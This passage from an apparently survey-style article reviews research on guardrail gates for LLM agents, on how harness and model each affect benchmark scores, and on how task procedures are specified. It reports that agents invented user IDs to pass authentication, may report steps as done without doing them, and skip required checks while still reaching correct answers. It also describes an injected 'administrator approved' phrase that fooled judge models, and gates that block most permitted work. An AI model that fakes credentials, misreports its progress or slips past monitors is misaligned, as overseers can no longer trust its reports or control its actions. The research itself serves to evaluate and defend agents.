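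For a limit of δ on the chance of an unsafe run with up to H steps, the method in *What Can Be Enforced?* sets the threshold at the k-th lowest of n example scores, where

k = (n + 1) × δ/H, rounded down.

If k is 0, the gate blocks everything. For a 10% limit over 20 steps, k stays at 0 until the operator has 199 examples. Using whole runs as the examples avoids dividing by H, but it assumes that past runs resemble future ones, which is a stronger assumption than that single past violations resemble future ones.

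The guarantee limits missed violations but not false blocks, so a gate that refuses every email satisfies it. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of examples, so the threshold chosen from an unlucky set can miss more violations than the limit allows.

The limit on unsafe runs also fails if an attacker can change what the judge reads. If tampering can raise the miss rate by at most η per step, the limit rises from δ to δ + Hη. With δ at 10%, H at 20 and η at 2 percentage points, the limit becomes 50%. An operator could set a stricter threshold to compensate, but only after finding an upper limit on η that holds for every attack.

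### A test of 23 judges

*What Can Be Enforced?* tried the method on 23 judges, including small open models, commercial models and one purpose-built safety filter. Each scored the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. Ordinary user requests made up 97 of the instructions, and the other 35 were ones an attacker might plant. The judges saw the instructions alone, without the tool calls or conversations that would surround them in use, so the results are weak evidence of how well the same models would judge live actions.

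Depending on the judge, the chance that a planted instruction scored higher than an ordinary one was between 66% and 86%, and larger models weren't consistently better. The paper repeatedly split the instructions in half, set a threshold on one half and tested it on the other. At a 5% limit on misses, all 23 gates blocked everything, because half of 35 violations is too few for k to reach 1. At 10%, Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, missed 1% of planted instructions but wrongly blocked 78% of ordinary requests. With so few examples, the formula sets the threshold at the lowest-scoring violation, so one planted instruction that looks harmless can make the gate refuse most requests.

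At a 20% limit, Gemma's measured miss rate was 13.8%, but the margin of error extended up to 26.4%, so the true rate could be above the limit. Across all judges and limits, the gate blocked everything in 24 of 92 combinations. In 26, the miss rate was within the limit even after allowing for error. In the other 42, the measured rate was within the limit but the margin of error extended above it.

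A guardrail can block far fewer permitted actions when its judge separates them well from forbidden ones. On a separate set of 60 hand-written actions, with a 10% limit, a 3-billion-parameter judge blocked 58% of permitted actions and a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 3%. That set was small and easier to classify, so 3% is probably too low an estimate for real work.

The paper also tested the effect of adding a short phrase to the planted instructions, claiming that an administrator had already approved them. At a fixed threshold, the phrase clearly raised the miss rate of eight of the 11 judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma's rose from 23% to 80%. The two Claude models' measured miss rates fell, but by no more than chance could explain. This attack can't affect a gate for the daily cap or the revocation rule, because the gate never reads the phrase.

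### When blocking changes what the agent does next

Error rates usually come from recorded runs in which no gate was active, so they can't show how an agent responds to being blocked. The agent may give up, find a permitted route or try another forbidden action.

*What Can Be Enforced?* proves that no analysis of ungated runs and judge scores alone can always determine how many harmless actions a gate would block. The proof compares two assistants whose first action is a violation half the time. If the gate allows that action, the next one is always harmless. If the gate blocks it, the cautious assistant's next action is harmless, but the stubborn assistant's is a violation half the time. The judge gives every action the same score, so to stop all violations, the gate must block every first action, and the stubborn assistant's second action as well. It therefore blocks an average of 0.5 harmless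 actions per run for the cautious assistant and 1 for the stubborn assistant. Without a gate, however, the two assistants' recorded runs and the judge's error rates would be identical.

A gate can make fewer false blocks if it keeps a record of what it has blocked. In another two-step example from the paper, a second attempt always gets the same score, but it is far more likely to be a violation if the first attempt looked dangerous. With unsafe runs limited to 5%, a gate that keeps a record of the first score makes an average of 0.55 false blocks per run. A gate that uses only the current score and the step number makes 0.86, and one that uses the same threshold at every step makes 1.14.

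The paper then ran a small agent on AgentDojo tasks containing planted instructions, with no gate, a strict gate, or a lenient gate. The strict gate used a 3-billion-parameter judge and a low threshold, while the lenient gate used a 7-billion-parameter judge and a higher threshold. A separate rerun compared the same 389 combinations of task and attack with and without each gate.

| | No gate | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
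|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks in 949 runs | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Rerun: attacks that succeeded only without the gate | n/a | 29 | 34 |
| Rerun: attacks that succeeded only with the gate | n/a | 22 | 5 |

The strict gate stopped most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do, and it also lowered task success. In one group of 560 office tasks, it blocked 85% of calls, although no attack succeeded without a gate. The lenient gate's effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

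The paper presents the attacks in the last row as proof that blocking can lead an agent to a new harmful course of action. That is plausible, but some of them may be due to ordinary variation between runs. Without any gate, 45 attacks succeeded on these 389 combinations in the main experiment and 38 in the rerun.

Ahad and colleagues tested AttriGuard, a gate that compares the agent's proposed call with what the agent would do if outside text had less influence, and tracked what happened after a block. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the gate reduced unauthorised outcomes from 17 of 70 runs to 2 of 70. The agent went on to do what the user wanted after 12 of the 13 blocks of unauthorised actions, but after none of the nine blocks of authorised actions. A false block therefore did much more harm in these runs than in Claude Code, where it usually leads to one retry.

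Whether a guardrail helps or harms can also depend on the agent and its environment. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that uses a language model to predict the consequences of each action and sends risky actions back for revision. On office-style computer tasks, the gate raised the safety scores of all four models. On simulated household tasks, it raised the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety from 20% to 33% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but lowered it from 28% to 21% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

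### What the theorems leave out

An exact gate enforces the rule as written, which may differ from what its author meant. The daily cap applies to each recipient, so if the gate identifies recipients by account number, a supplier with two accounts can receive twice the cap. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send one, however obscure. He advises testing the written rule on particular scenarios and looking for unintended results. The airline's undefined term "business flight" creates the same kind of problem.

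The theorems also assume that the recorded state is true. The daily cap needs a trustworthy clock. A rule that the agent must identify a customer before opening an account needs a record of the customer's identity, which the agent may supply. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that agents on τ-bench have invented user IDs to get past authentication checks. If the gate checks only that an ID is present, it will apply its rule correctly and still accept an invented ID. Anthropic accepts a related weakness in Claude Code. Its gate doesn't read tool results because they may contain planted instructions, so it can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a query from one it made up.

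Finally, every action must pass through the gate, and the agent must not be able to alter the gate's record. Schneider states both as assumptions, but real software can violate them by accident. In the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested, some interventions left the program in a state that let the next group of tool calls skip the usual check. Of 168 sensitive calls, 18 ran unchecked, and two of those had the unauthorised effect the gate was meant to prevent.

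## Experiments that compare the model with the software around it

An airline whose agent keeps making forbidden cancellations can switch to a better model or improve the harness around its current one. To find out which helps more, researchers change one and hold the other fixed. The measured effect of the harness ranges from almost eight times the effect of the model to close to zero. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in which models and harnesses each study compared.

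### What two years of new models improved

Rabanser and colleagues used one harness per benchmark and changed the model. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026. The agents worked on the 26 airline tasks with sound answer keys and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark in which a general assistant has to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps.

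Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reran the tasks with five rewordings of each instruction, with tool faults injected at a rate of 20%, and with changed data formats, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. One possible reason is that the airline tasks have a small set of tools and valid actions, while the open web in GAIA gives an agent many more ways to make mistakes.

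Some parts of reliability did improve. Confidence scores from recent models, especially Anthropic's, are much closer to the models' actual success rates. Recent models also break the airline's rules much less often, though wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. But on GAIA, newer models' confidence scores are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. An agent that is 80% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide which cases to pass to staff.

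Consistency improved least. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so that the model would always choose its most likely next word, but agents still solved a task on one attempt and failed it on another. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. The measure may also favor weak models, because an agent that fails every time counts as consistent.

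Agents also chose similar actions from run to run but varied their order. Suppose an airline agent looks up the customer, the reservation and the flight on one run, and the reservation, the customer and the flight on the next. A score based on the mix of actions is 1, because the mix is identical. A score based on order is 0.33, because turning one sequence into the other takes two edits in a sequence of three. The order score can never exceed the mix score, because any difference in the mix also changes the sequence. Some gap is therefore expected, but the one in the experiment was large, and the researchers attribute it to weak planning. The order of two lookups hardly matters, but it matters a lot whether the agent checks that the new flight has a seat before it cancels the old booking.

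Most models performed well despite tool faults and changed formats, but rewording an instruction still lowered the success of several, mainly on GAIA. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found a similar weakness in models working without tools. It groups 544 prompts into families of four close variants. Leading models almost always succeeded at least once, but many did not succeed on every variant and every repeat. About half of this shortfall came from variants that a model always got wrong, and half from variation between runs.

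The good results on tool faults may only mean that the faults were mild. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) ran agents on matched tasks with and without added hazards. With hazards, the five strongest models fell from 92.9% to 46.3%, while the five weakest, which started with lower scores, fell by 24.5 points. For 12 of 13 models, even the best of four attempts with hazards was worse than a single attempt without them.

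Rabanser and colleagues warn that other harnesses could produce different reliability profiles. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which also hosts their results, shows how much a harness can affect accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 scored much higher on the CORE-Bench benchmark with a harness built on Claude Code than with the leaderboard's original one. The leaderboard's team declared the benchmark solved as a result, though part of the gain came from correcting grading errors by hand.

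### Splitting a score between model and harness

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that a benchmark score belongs to a pair of model and harness and not to the model alone. If researchers run every model in every harness, the variance of the scores splits exactly into three parts:

total variance = model + harness + interaction.

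The model part is the variance of the models' average scores, each taken over all harnesses. The harness part is the variance of the harnesses' average scores, each taken over all models. The interaction is the remaining variance, and it measures how far particular pairs of model and harness do better or worse than expected from the two averages. For example, a harness that makes an agent check its work should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one.

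Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Each combination attempted every task twice, for a total of 1,800 attempts. The minimal harness kept the whole history in the context and never retried a failed tool call. The improved harness summarised old steps, retrieved the relevant ones and retried failed calls. The full harness also checked each step, looked for loops and could return to an earlier state.

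| Tasks solved (%) | Minimal | Improved | Full | Range across harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 8.5 |
| Range across models | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | |

The variance across harnesses for a fixed model averages 18.48 squared percentage points, which is 7.80 times the average variance across models for a fixed harness (2.37). *MedicalHarness* (2026) points out that both kinds of average include the interaction between model and harness. When the three parts are separated, the harness accounts for 88% of the variance in the table, the model for 3% and the interaction for 9%.

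*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons for running each combination only once or twice, which makes it hard to tell a harness effect from ordinary variation between runs. No score in this grid changed by more than one point between the two runs, so such variation is unlikely to explain gaps of 8.5 to 13 points.

The evidence on rankings is weaker. Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses give nine comparisons, and in six of them the better model in one harness was the worse one in the other. But three of the six reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts. The models concerned were tied in the first of the two runs.

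In the logs, agents using the minimal harness often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps or lost track of what they had learned. The full harness caught failed edits and test commands that had tested nothing. Much of the harness effect in the grid therefore comes from better context and added checks. All the runs in the full harness cost about $78, only slightly more than the $71 for the minimal harness, where longer contexts offset some of the savings.

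### A harness swap on research tasks

*DeltaScience* (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models and harder tasks. Its 65 tasks come from current research and industry, and include reconstructing the boundary of a fusion plasma and planning the synthesis of a molecule. It tested 11 pairs of model and harness five times on each task, for 3,575 runs, and scored each result from 0 to 100. A few pairs shared a model or a harness, which allows direct comparisons.

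| What changed | What stayed fixed | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness: CodeBuddy to DSH | HY4 | +11.0 | 6.7 to 15.4 |
| Model: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to HY4 | DSH | +6.0 | 1.5 to 10.5 |
| Model: HY4 Flash to HY4 | CodeBuddy | +5.1 | 0.7 to 9.7 |

Swapping the harness changed the score about twice as much as either model swap. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in DSH scored 32.3, ahead of HY4, the stronger model, which scored 27.3 in CodeBuddy. Fewer timeouts explain part of the gain, but DSH still led by 8.6 points without the runs that timed out or crashed. CodeBuddy also scored zero on all 11 tasks that required specialised chemistry tools, which accounts for about two points of DSH's 11-point lead.

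The harness probably mattered more here, but the intervals overlap, so this isn't certain. The comparison also covers only one model in two harnesses, and the model swaps were between fairly similar models. Scores across the whole leaderboard range from 19.8 to 61.3, but model and harness usually change together, so most of that range can't be attributed to either. For the same reason, the variance split in DeltaScience treats each model-harness pair as a unit. Differences in task difficulty explain 52.3% of the variance, and the choice of pair explains 15.9%. The remaining 31.8% is noise or reflects pairs that are good at some tasks and bad at others.

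### A study in which the harness hardly mattered

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, found the opposite in more than 25,000 runs. They tested three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) in two harnesses across eight scientific domains.

They first measured each model's knowledge and reasoning with separate questions for each domain. Their method, item response theory, estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the questions together. The chance that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is

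1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A second statistical model then predicted success on the real tasks from these abilities, the domain and scope of the task, the harness and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that this model explained, and the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%. The harness accounted for 1.5% and the length of the tool descriptions for 0.1%.

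Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better harnesses alone can't repair the agents' reasoning. The 1.5% is weak support for this broad claim, because the two harnesses were nearly the same. In one, the model wrote its reasoning and tool calls as a single text, and in the other it made tool calls in a structured format. Both used the same tools and surrounding program. The study also counted tools as part of the environment, so it held fixed most of what Zhang and colleagues varied, including the checks and the summarising of old steps.

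Another of their experiments supports the conclusion better. They gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run on the same task. When the task was to build a machine-learning pipeline, one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate. When the task was to identify an unknown compound, the steps helped only if they covered nearly the whole solution. On tasks of this second kind, the chance of succeeding on all of four to six attempts fell below 5%. If a model can't form and test a hypothesis, a harness that keeps its notes in order is unlikely to make up for that.

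### How the choice of models and harnesses changes the ratio

A ratio of harness variance to model variance describes the systems in a study as much as it describes agents in general. Zhang and colleagues chose three models that scored within one point of each other on a coding leaderboard, and they designed their minimal harness to have no retries or checks. Both choices raise the ratio, and the grid above shows by how much:

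- Without the minimal harness, the ratio falls from 7.80 to about 3.3.
- If Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower in every harness, the variance across harnesses would have stayed at 18.48, but the average variance across models would have risen from 2.37 to about 104. The ratio would have been 0.18.

The second case resembles the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, whose models differed greatly in ability. In one chemistry domain, the strongest and weakest models were more than five standard units apart in reasoning. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and to leading models of similar ability. An airline choosing between this year's leading models may gain more from the harness than from the choice of model, while one still using a model from 2024 will probably gain more from replacing it.

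Studies that cover more tasks and models also tend to find that the model affects scores more than the harness does. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared scores across many benchmarks and found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times as large as the gap between the best and worst harnesses. Its analysis assumes that each harness adds the same number of points to every model's score, so it can't show whether some harnesses work better with particular models.

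*When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark. One cause may be training on runs from a single harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a finding that models fine-tuned this way lost up to 29 points in another harness, while base models' scores varied far less.

*Harness-Bench* (2026), which covered ten models, seven harnesses and 274 tasks, showed a clear tendency for stronger models to depend less on the harness only when grading was more lenient. When a score of 0.8 counted as a pass, models with higher average scores varied less from harness to harness, with a rank correlation of −0.73. When only a full score counted, the correlation was +0.16, which is too weak to show a clear relationship among ten models. A strong model may get most of a task right in any harness but still depend on the harness to finish it.

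### Does a better harness make an agent more consistent?

Most of these comparisons measure average success, so they don't show whether a harness makes an agent succeed repeatedly. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) looked at both. It had six models write programs for engineering simulations, first in a single pass and then in two harnesses, with five trials on each of 17 tasks. Compared with the single pass, a simple harness raised the chance of at least one success in three attempts for all six models, but it raised the chance of succeeding in all three for only four. The highest chance of succeeding in all three was 78.8%, for Claude Opus 5 in the other harness, OpenHands.

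In DeltaScience, replacing the CodeBuddy harness with DSH raised the number of tasks HY4 passed at least once from 19 to 29 of 65, but the number it passed on all five attempts rose only from three to seven. A harness that lets an agent try again after an error can turn some failures into successes without making the agent's behaviour predictable.

*When Agents Fail* measured both task success and valid completion, meaning whether a run finished properly, and found that different pairs of model and harness did best on each. An operator who picks the pair with the highest task success may therefore not get the one that completes its runs most reliably.

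### Consistency in the newest models

The newest models Rabanser and colleagues tested date from mid-2026, and later results are more encouraging. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, such as refunds, insurance claims and requests for computer access. Each model attempted every task 20 times with the same prompts and tools, and a program checked the final state of the database. The table compares these results with those of DeltaScience, where each model had five attempts.

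| Study | Model | Success on one attempt | Success on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (20 attempts) | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% |
| | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| DeltaScience (5 attempts) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 55.7% | 49.2% |
| | GPT-6.2 Sol | 46.2% | 36.9% |
| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 29.5% | 15.4% |

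GPT-6 Astra was slightly less accurate than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a single attempt, but it solved more than twice as many tasks on all 20 attempts. The harness can't explain this difference because both models used the same one. The harness might contribute to differences in DeltaScience, where both GPT-6.2 models ran in OpenAI's own Codex.

GPT-6 Astra's failures are thus more predictable, though it still failed at least once on more than half of the tasks. In 97% of its failed runs, the main problem was that it didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup. Li and colleagues note that agents sometimes carried on after such errors as if the action had succeeded.

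On easier tasks, the best models now lose little when they must succeed on every attempt. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 tasks that involved chains of calls to other software. The models solved between 85.4% and 92.3% of the tasks at least once, but the share they solved on all five attempts ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. Requiring success every time lowered the scores of leading models by 1.8 to 3.8 points and that of GPT-5.4 mini by 26.3. An operator who chooses a small model to save money may therefore give up more reliability than its average score suggests.

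Leading models still differ in consistency. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran the same 50 tasks and found that results changed between runs on 18% of them for a GPT Sol model and 46% for a Claude Sonnet model. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test on unfamiliar code, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on all five attempts for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. But Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 would therefore suit a programmer who can test several attempts, while GPT-6 Astra would suit an airline's customer service, which needs consistent results.

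Claude Fable 5.1 was the least consistent model on individual tasks in that test, although its overall score varied less from run to run than any other model's. In each run it did better on some tasks and worse on others, and these changes cancelled out in the average. An agent with a stable benchmark score can therefore still grant a customer's request one day and refuse the same request the next.

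## Experiments on how the task process is specified

An airline that wants its agent to treat the same request the same way every time can write more exact instructions or fix the order of the agent's steps. In experiments, more exact instructions have made agents succeed much more often. A fixed order makes agents skip fewer required checks, but whether it also makes them more accurate depends on the model and how much the task branches.

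### From a goal to a program

The airline could specify its cancellation process in five ways, from loosest to strictest:

1. It states only a goal, such as settling the customer's request without paying refunds she isn't owed.
2. It puts a procedure in the prompt in ordinary prose, telling the agent to check the booking, decide whether the customer qualifies, and then cancel or refuse.
3. It writes the procedure as exact rules. The agent MUST call the lookup tool with the reservation number, and MUST refuse to cancel an uninsured economy ticket more than 24 hours after booking unless the airline has cancelled the flight. It SHOULD explain the refusal.
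4. A server holds these rules and releases one step at a time. The agent first sees only the instruction to look up the booking, and gets the next instruction after it reports the result.
5. A program runs the process. It looks up the booking and applies the rules itself, and it calls the model only to interpret the customer's message and word the reply.

The capitalised words come from RFC 2119, a 1997 document on how to write internet standards. It defines MUST as an absolute requirement and SHOULD as a recommendation.

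*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) distinguishes advisory order from enforced order. In the first three forms, the order is advisory because the model can skip or rearrange the written steps. In the last two, software outside the model enforces the order. The server's control is weaker than the program's because the server moves on when the agent reports that a step is finished. An agent could therefore report a lookup it never made, whereas the program makes the lookup itself. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) makes the general point that restricting a model's options requires a mechanism that works independently of the model.

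*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that loops, branches and sequences belong in code. If the task is to fetch eight web pages, summarise each and write a report, a three-line loop always covers all eight. A model that manages the loop itself has to keep track of its progress, and however capable it is, it isn't guaranteed to cover every page. This is true, but it doesn't show how often a good model would miss one.

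Code also uses fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process). According to *Progressive Crystallization* (2026), a task uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens when agents direct the work, 1,000 to 5,000 when code runs the steps and calls a model only for interpretation, and zero when code does everything. The paper proposes starting with an agent and turning its proven routines into code.

### A benchmark made from operating procedures

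Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2026) built *SOP-Bench* from standard operating procedures, the written instructions that companies give their staff. Experts in 12 business areas wrote procedures for jobs such as classifying dangerous goods, registering patients and verifying business customers. A language model then generated the tools and data for more than 2,000 tasks, and people checked them. Each task has a known correct answer.

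Such procedures are often vague. One American clinic's registration procedure includes two separate steps for verifying a patient's insurance, with no instructions for doing it and no reason for doing it twice. Experienced staff can fill such gaps, but an agent may not. Nandi and colleagues kept such ambiguities in the benchmark and added unneeded tools. The video classification procedure comes with 25 tools, several of which do nearly the same thing.

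Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) measured average success rates of 27% and 48% for two agent designs on the benchmark's first version. On the 2026 version, the best success rate in each domain was between 57% and 100%. Newer models did not always do better. With the same agent design, Claude 4 Opus completed 72.4% of tasks, while the later Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 63.3%. Opus models are larger than Sonnet models, so this comparison does not separate the effects of age and size, but it is still a reason to test a new model on the actual procedure before switching to it.

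### What exact wording adds

An agent can also get the right answer on SOP-Bench without following the procedure. Schabert and Peters therefore report a grounded success rate, which counts a correct answer only if the agent called at least half of the tools expected for the task. They first ran DeepSeek V3.2 with four versions of the procedures from 12 domains.

| Version of the procedure | Correct answers | Grounded success |
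|---|---|---|
| Original prose | 60.8% | 60.6% |
| Original prose plus tool descriptions | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| Exact rules with MUST and SHOULD | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| The same rules, one step at a time | 78.0% | 77.8% |

The rewrite raised success from 61% to 83%, a larger gain than most of the changes of model or harness in the last section. In early trials, adding the capitalised words alone made almost no difference. The rewrite worked once it also named the tool and parameters for each step, gave exact thresholds for decisions and covered unusual cases. For example, it replaced an instruction to calculate a safety score with one to call a particular scoring tool.

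Exact rules also made shortcuts easier, because a model given the thresholds can sometimes infer the answer from the task description. The share of correct answers that were ungrounded rose from 0.3% to 5.1%. Grounded correct answers accounted for 17.8 points of the 21.8-point gain.

### Releasing one step at a time

The main experiment compared the third and fourth forms of specification across 13 domains, four open-weight models and 15,475 trials. Each model attempted every task once with all the exact rules in its prompt and once with a server releasing the same rules step by step. The experiment measured adherence as the share of runs in which the agent called at least half of the expected tools. The results exclude one domain because its procedure branches too widely for this measure.

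| Model | Adherence | Correct but ungrounded (share of runs) | Grounded success | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 4.5% → 0.3% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 3.1% → 0.2% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 2.1% → 0.2% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 2.3% → 0.2% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

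Ungrounded answers were rare overall but common in one domain. In the procedure for verifying business customers, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that skipped most of the checks. Delivering the procedure step by step cut this to 0% to 8%. A bank that looked only at final answers would have counted these runs as successes, but an agent that skips the checks will also approve a fraudulent company whose application looks normal.

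*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found a similar problem on τ-bench with a broader test that also covers what the agent tells the customer. Depending on the model, 27% to 78% of the reported successes contained a violation.

Step-by-step delivery raised the grounded success of Ministral, the small model, by 6.5 points, mainly because more of its correct answers were grounded. A fall in ungrounded answers accounted for 4.2 points. The other 2.3 came from additional correct answers, an increase that could be due to chance.

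The three larger models gave fewer correct answers. DeepSeek lost only correct answers that had relied on shortcuts it could no longer take. GLM lost 1.9 points from shortcut answers and 2.9 points from grounded answers, so the new delivery also made it worse at some tasks it had been doing properly. The loss in grounded answers is uncertain, because it becomes a gain of 0.8 points when domains, rather than runs, are weighted equally.

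Agents' tool sequences became somewhat more alike. Within a domain, the share of runs that used the most common sequence rose from 53–74% to 58–79%, though the rise was clear only for DeepSeek and GLM. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so these figures measure consistency across different tasks, not across repeated attempts at the same task.

In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) repeated the same tasks 100 times each with two small models. Fixing the order of steps and tools made identical runs more common in one of four comparisons and less common in two. The runs differed mainly because the models worded their written plans differently each time, which was harmless because their actions hardly varied. Once the harness required plans in a fixed format, 98% to 100% of runs were identical, partly because a standard version of the plan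 was recorded in place of the model's own words.

Step-by-step delivery cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, because the harness resent the growing conversation to the model at every step. Ministral still cost $0.010 per task this way, compared with $0.021 for Kimi with all the rules in its prompt. But Kimi's grounded success was 18 points higher, so the saving is worthwhile only where mistakes do little harm.

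The experiment can't show that enforcement itself caused the gains, because step-by-step delivery also gave the model shorter instructions and some extra advice, such as to treat an empty tool result as a success. Schabert and Peters suggest also testing an agent that sees one step at a time but can ask for any step. Before the main experiment, they corrected errors in the rules using only records from step-by-step runs on the same tasks, which may have favored step-by-step delivery.

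### How much of a procedure an agent must follow

The adherence threshold is lenient. If a task has eight expected tools, a run that calls any four of them counts as following the procedure, even if it calls them in the wrong order or ignores their results. Schabert and Peters set the threshold at half of the expected tools because a branching procedure often legitimately lets an agent stop early or skip a tool. Changing the threshold to 30% or 70% made little difference to grounded success.

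The result reverses for two models when adherence requires calling every expected tool. Under this standard, step-by-step delivery lowered adherence from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. Both models abandoned the procedure less often but more often missed one or two tools. The share of runs that called at least half of the tools, but not all, rose from about 5% to 15% for GLM and from about 6% to 16% for Kimi.

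One possible reason is that the models reported steps as finished without calling the tool, since the server would have accepted those reports. Another is that the lists of expected tools were wrong. SOP-Bench doesn't record which tools each task needs, so for two branching domains Schabert and Peters listed the tools that most correct runs used when all the rules were in the prompt. A step-by-step run that reached the right answer by another valid route would then look incomplete. When they based the lists on correct step-by-step runs instead, the runs with all the rules in the prompt looked worse by a similar amount.

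The data can't show which explanation is right. The small model gave fewer ungrounded answers under every definition of "ungrounded" tested, but whether the larger models did depends on the definition. The evidence that step-by-step delivery makes the larger models do the whole procedure is therefore weak.

### Programs that call a model for parts of the task

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) tested the strictest form of process specification, using a travel-planning program that calls a model for limited choices, such as picking a restaurant. The program removes restaurants already in the plan from the options, so the model can't choose one twice. The paper compared this program with ATLAS, a Google system in which several agents follow rules in their prompts. Both used Claude Sonnet 4 on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip requests.

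| | ATLAS | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that met every constraint | 18.0% | 35.6% |
| Violations of commonsense rules | 275 | 11 |
| Violations of the user's explicit requirements | 265 | 336 |

The paper's headline figure, a 96% reduction in violations, covers only commonsense rules, such as returning to the starting city. Violations of explicit requirements, such as the budget, rose by 27%, while total violations fell by 36%. Qiu and colleagues say their program mainly checked the commonsense rules, and that adding checks for the explicit requirements would reduce those violations too.

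Even the smaller reduction is uncertain, because the violation counts don't fit the pass rates. Only 54% of the program's plans satisfied all the commonsense rules, so 1,000 plans must have contained at least 450 violations, not 11. The pass rate of 35.56% also can't come from 1,000 plans, but it matches 64 out of 180, the size of the benchmark's validation set. The two systems may therefore have been tested on different tasks.

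In a fairer comparison, the other systems received the program's rules as text in their prompts. On 100 tasks, the program scored 37.2 and ATLAS scored 24.5. This suggests that enforcing a rule improves results more than stating it in a prompt, which is plausible for a check as simple as whether a restaurant is already on a list. But the paper defines the score as the average share of constraints satisfied, and by that definition its main results would give about 71 and 64, so it isn't clear what the reported scores measure.

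Alibaba also uses such programs to diagnose software failures. One of them copies a server's memory, which briefly freezes the server. Engineers had been seeing about six incidents a quarter in which a copy was made while customers were using the server. The program now makes the copy only after the server has stopped receiving traffic, and the incidents have ended. It is clear how this change would prevent them, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

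Two other studies held more of the system constant. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed workflows written for 19 tasks with an agent that planned its own steps, using the same model and tools. The fixed workflows were generally cheaper and more accurate. On questions about financial reports, the workflow got 75% right, while the agent got 32% and cost about eight times as much. On a set of puzzles about a table of penguins, however, the workflow got 63%, the agent 72%, and a single call to the model without tools 93%. Dividing a task into steps can make it harder if the model could already do it in one step.

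Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, translated programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python, and varied only whether code or the model controlled the order of work. With a fixed order, the translations passed slightly more tests on average, and the worst runs were slightly better. With the model in control, the share of runs that produced a translation passing every test was 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points higher, possibly because the model could choose how to repair a failed attempt. These differences are small. The fixed order more clearly reduced cost, using up to 3.5 times fewer tokens.

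### A specialist workflow for structural engineering

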